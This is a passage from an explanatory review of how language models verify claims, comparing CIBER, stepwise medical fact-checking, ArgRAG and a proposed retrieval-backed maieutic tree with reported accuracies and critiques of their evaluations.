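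The last two questions resemble the negation test in maieutic prompting, since a consistent reader should change its answer when the question is reversed. But maieutic prompting uses the test to decide which explanations to keep, whereas CIBER keeps every answer and lowers the confidence score when answers contradict each other.

The questions are also not true opposites, because the right answer to both paraphrases is no when a study neither supports nor refutes the claim. The prompt offers "I am not sure" as a third option, but if the model answers no twice, the program records one Refute and, after the swap, one Support.

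CIBER has three ways of combining the answers. One averages the shares of each answer, and another gives more weight to the group of questions with the less varied answers. The third uses the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. Let a be the shares among the first two questions and c the shares among the last two after the swap, with subscripts S, R and N for the three answers. The score for Support is

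m(S) = (a_S·c_S + a_S·c_N + a_N·c_S) / (1 − K), where K = a_R·c_S + a_S·c_R.

The formula treats a neutral answer as compatible with anything, so it can return a verdict of Support even when most of the answers were neutral. For example, if both groups give 30% Support and 70% Neutral, and neither group is discounted, then K is 0 and the score for Support is 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.51. In the experiments, the three ways differed little, with accuracies of 66.0% to 66.9% for GPT-3.5 and 63.8% to 67.7% for GPT-4.

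### Two claims and 240 abstracts

The experiments used only two claims, that human activities cause climate change and that vaccination is linked to autism. For each claim, the researchers collected 60 real abstracts and had ChatGPT write another 60, divided equally between supporting, refuting and neutral. The researchers had difficulty getting GPT-3.5 to write abstracts supporting the autism claim, so they first had it write one against the claim and then asked for one with the opposing view.

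The table shows accuracy in percent. Giving every abstract the same label would score 33.3%.

| Abstracts | GPT-3.5, ordinary RAG | GPT-3.5, CIBER | GPT-4, ordinary RAG | GPT-4, CIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, written by ChatGPT | 70.8 | 85.8 | 70.8 | 81.7 |
| Climate, real | 46.7 | 59.2 | 50.8 | 56.7 |
| Autism, written by ChatGPT | 47.5 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 65.0 |
| Autism, real | 42.5 | 58.3 | 55.0 | 63.3 |
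| All 240 | 51.9 | 66.7 | 56.3 | 66.7 |

With the much weaker GPT-2, CIBER scored 35.0%, hardly better than guessing. The gains for the two larger models are too big to be chance on the full set, though some of the gains on single sets of 60 could be chance. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers searched for the best weighting between the two groups of questions and mention no separate data for that search.

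These scores measure how well CIBER identifies an abstract's position on a claim, not how well it checks whether the claim is true. CIBER is correct to label an abstract that reports a link between vaccines and autism as Support, even though the claim is false. The experiments don't test how well the search works or how to reach one verdict from papers that disagree.

Most of the improvement also came from repetition and paraphrase rather than the reversed questions. With only the first two questions, GPT-3.5 scored 64.8% and GPT-4 scored 66.0%, which accounts for 12.9 of the 14.8 points gained with GPT-3.5 and 9.8 of the 10.4 gained with GPT-4. Adding the reversed questions raised accuracy by another 1.9 and 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. With the reversed questions alone, the models scored only 45.4% and 54.6%.

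Wang and colleagues think the program misread many of the replies. When asked whether the climate claim was false, GPT-3.5 once began with "Yes" but explained that the claim was not necessarily false, and another time began with "No" and explained that it was not false. Both replies favour the claim, but the program read only the first word, so it recorded opposite verdicts. Maieutic prompting avoids this problem by negating the sentence and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". CIBER's results are therefore weak evidence for or against negation tests in general.

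### Follow-up questions about medical claims

Vladika, Hacajová and Matthes (2025), in *Step-by-Step Fact Verification System for Medical Claims with Explainable Reasoning*, use documents differently. A language model writes a question about the claim, the system answers it, and the model is asked whether it now knows enough for a verdict. If not, it writes another question, up to five in total. For a claim that a therapy called EMDR works similarly to exposure therapy, the questions included how EMDR works and how the two differ. Unlike maieutic explanations, these questions don't commit the model in advance to calling the claim true or false.

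The researchers compared web search with the model's internal knowledge as sources of evidence. In one version, the system uses the first five result snippets from DuckDuckGo. In the other, the model answers its own questions without searching. They compared both with an older pipeline that retrieves documents, selects passages and uses an NLI model to reach a verdict. The datasets were HealthFC (everyday health questions turned into claims), CoVERT (claims from Twitter) and SciFact.

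Their F1 measures how well the system finds supported claims, not false ones, and most claims are supported. The next table therefore includes the score for labelling every claim "supported". The last two columns show how many false claims GPT-4o-mini caught, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Dataset | F1, everything "supported" | F1, best older pipeline | F1, memory | F1, web | False claims caught, memory | False claims caught, web |
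|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthFC | 76.4 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 54 of 125 | 52 of 125 |
| CoVERT | 85.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 85.9 | 43 of 66 | 45 of 66 |
| SciFact | 79.4 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 87.6 | 163 of 237 | 181 of 237 |

Vladika and colleagues report gains of 4.3, 3.4 and 4.9 points over the older pipeline. The first gain came from the version that used memory, and the other two came from the version that used web search. On CoVERT, the winning score is only 0.2 points above the score from labeling every claim as supported. The gains can't be credited to the follow-up questions alone, because the older pipeline used a much smaller model and the study has no run in which GPT-4o-mini judges each claim in one step.

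Searching clearly helped only on SciFact. Its claims come from sentences in medical papers that cite other research, so a search may well lead back to the cited study. Everyday health advice is probably so common in training data that GPT-4o-mini has less to gain from looking it up. The result depends on the model, though, since Llama 3.1 70B improved from 73.9% to 80.8% on HealthFC when it could search.

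Search results are often incomplete, so these figures don't show how much good evidence could help. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) gives a closer estimate by providing models with the correct evidence for each claim and comparing their accuracy with and without it. The gain was small on HoVER and reached 20 percentage points on FEVEROUS, a set of claims about Wikipedia text and tables.

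### When the sources disagree

Bad evidence can be worse than none. In *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025), ordinary retrieval methods scored lower than the same model without any documents in 46 of 48 comparisons. The sources help to explain this. The methods searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to check one dataset, of public health claims, and Reddit discussions to check the other, of claims by US presidential candidates.

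ArgRAG, the system the paper proposes, is closer to maieutic prompting. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and then labels the relations between the passages. The claim and every passage start with a strength of 0.5. A formula then updates these strengths until they settle, with strong supporters raising a statement's strength and strong opponents lowering it. The claim counts as true if it ends at 0.5 or higher. The formula does much the same job as the MAX-SAT solver, but uses passages instead of the model's own explanations.

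ArgRAG beat the model without documents in every setting, by about 1 point with GPT-3.5 on the health claims and 6 points with GPT-4.1-mini. In a later, less favourable comparison from *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), ArgRAG reached 62.3% on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, with ten passages per claim. A simpler retrieval baseline reached 80.0%, and the paper's own method, which tells the model which passages remain acceptable after accounting for objections from other passages, reached 80.5%.

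The same paper shows that such structure helps less when the documents already agree. On CONFACT, a dataset with conflicting evidence, the notes about surviving passages raised accuracy by 8.5 points over the baseline when at least one passage did not survive, but by only 2.5 points when all of them did. All passages survived in 73% of the CONFACT cases and in 94% of the cases in another dataset.

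### A maieutic tree that checks its reasons against documents

A maieutic tree could be attached to retrieval by replacing the model's belief in each explanation with evidence from a document. This is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it in full. The steps would be:

1. The model writes reasons for True and for False, as before.
2. The program uses each reason as a search query and retrieves a few passages.
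3. An NLI model estimates the probability that a passage entails the reason and the probability that it contradicts it. The difference between the two replaces the belief weight.
4. If the passages are silent about a reason, the program asks for further reasons behind it. If they settle it, the branch ends.
5. The solver combines these weights with the links between the sentences.

In the Anna Berg example, the model rated as true the false reason that her obituary appeared in 1951, and the solver wrongly accepted that year by 1.8 to 1.4. Suppose a search finds an obituary from 1957 that contradicts this reason with a weight of 0.9, and a journal page that supports the 1955 experiment with a weight of 0.8. If the links keep their weight of 0.6, the totals are 2.3 for True and 2.9 for False, so the solver correctly returns False.

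Anyone who has found the obituary can read the year of death in it and doesn't need a tree. The tree would be worth building mainly when no source states the answer directly, for instance if only the 1955 experiment is documented online. The reasons for and against the claim would then provide search terms that the claim itself doesn't contain.

Retrieved documents would correct false explanations, but they would not help when an explanation is true but irrelevant to the statement. Such explanations may have caused some of the wrong verdicts in *Maieutic Prompting*.

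The closest method researchers have tried is RAG-ArgLLM, from *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025). A model reads five news abstracts and writes a tree of arguments for and against a prediction, but the program doesn't check each finished argument against a document. On 388 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, adding news raised the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 from 68% to 81% in one setting. On another collection, adding news raised Llama-3's accuracy from 63% to 75% when every prediction started with a neutral score, but lowered it from 75% to 50% when the model set the starting score. These mixed results are weak evidence of how the proposal would do on established facts, because no article can yet state the answer to a forecasting question.

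### More calls and new kinds of error

CIBER asks four questions 10 times each, which takes 40 calls per paper, or 200 for five papers. The proposed tree would need up to 18 searches and, with five passages per explanation, up to 90 comparisons. These comparisons take little compute with a small NLI model, but using a language model to answer CIBER's questions for every pair of explanation and passage would take up to 3,600 calls for one claim.

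When a source is missing, the program has to guess or abstain. ArgRAG falls back on the model's memory when every passage is irrelevant. This lets the system still answer, but for an obscure fact it means relying on the model's memory again, just where documents were most needed.

Judging whether a passage supports a claim is also hard, as CIBER's scores of 57% to 63% on real abstracts suggest. One abstract labelled as supporting human-caused climate change is about carbon and water on a farm in Washington State, and the printed extract contains nothing about what causes climate change. Another, labelled as refuting the autism claim, reports measurements of mercury in children's hair and blood. Readers can connect it to vaccines only if they know that some vaccines contained a mercury compound. An NLI model could reasonably classify both abstracts as neutral, so some of its apparent errors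 may be due to wrong labels.

A system can interpret a source correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion if the source is wrong. One of CIBER's real abstracts reports more autism where more children had been vaccinated. A system that gives every paper equal weight would count that abstract as evidence for a false claim.

Models also don't always follow the evidence they are given. Vladika and colleagues saw cases where all the evidence pointed to "refuted" but the system still answered "supported". They attribute some errors to the model's stored knowledge overriding the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found signs of the same tendency in models' internal activity, especially on climate claims.

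### Checking without a source

Checking claims from memory can still be worthwhile. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, point out that a search can add hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim, and that its value depends on the query and on the collection's coverage and currency. They suggest using memory-based checks during training or while a model is writing, when searching for every sentence would be slow. Such checks are also the only option when no relevant source is available. The HealthFC results suggest that they need not be worse than searching for common health claims.

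In *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of 64 papers, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) instead stress the importance of validated outside evidence. But they excluded studies that looked only at a model's internal consistency, so their review can't show which approach works better.

However, maieutic prompting may not be the best way to use a model's memory. Its belief weights are based on the model's output probabilities. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets and found that methods based on these probabilities often did worse than those that read the model's internal activity. INTRA, which did best on average, trains small classifiers on the activity in the model's middle layers. It therefore needs labelled claims and access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't give users of their commercial models.
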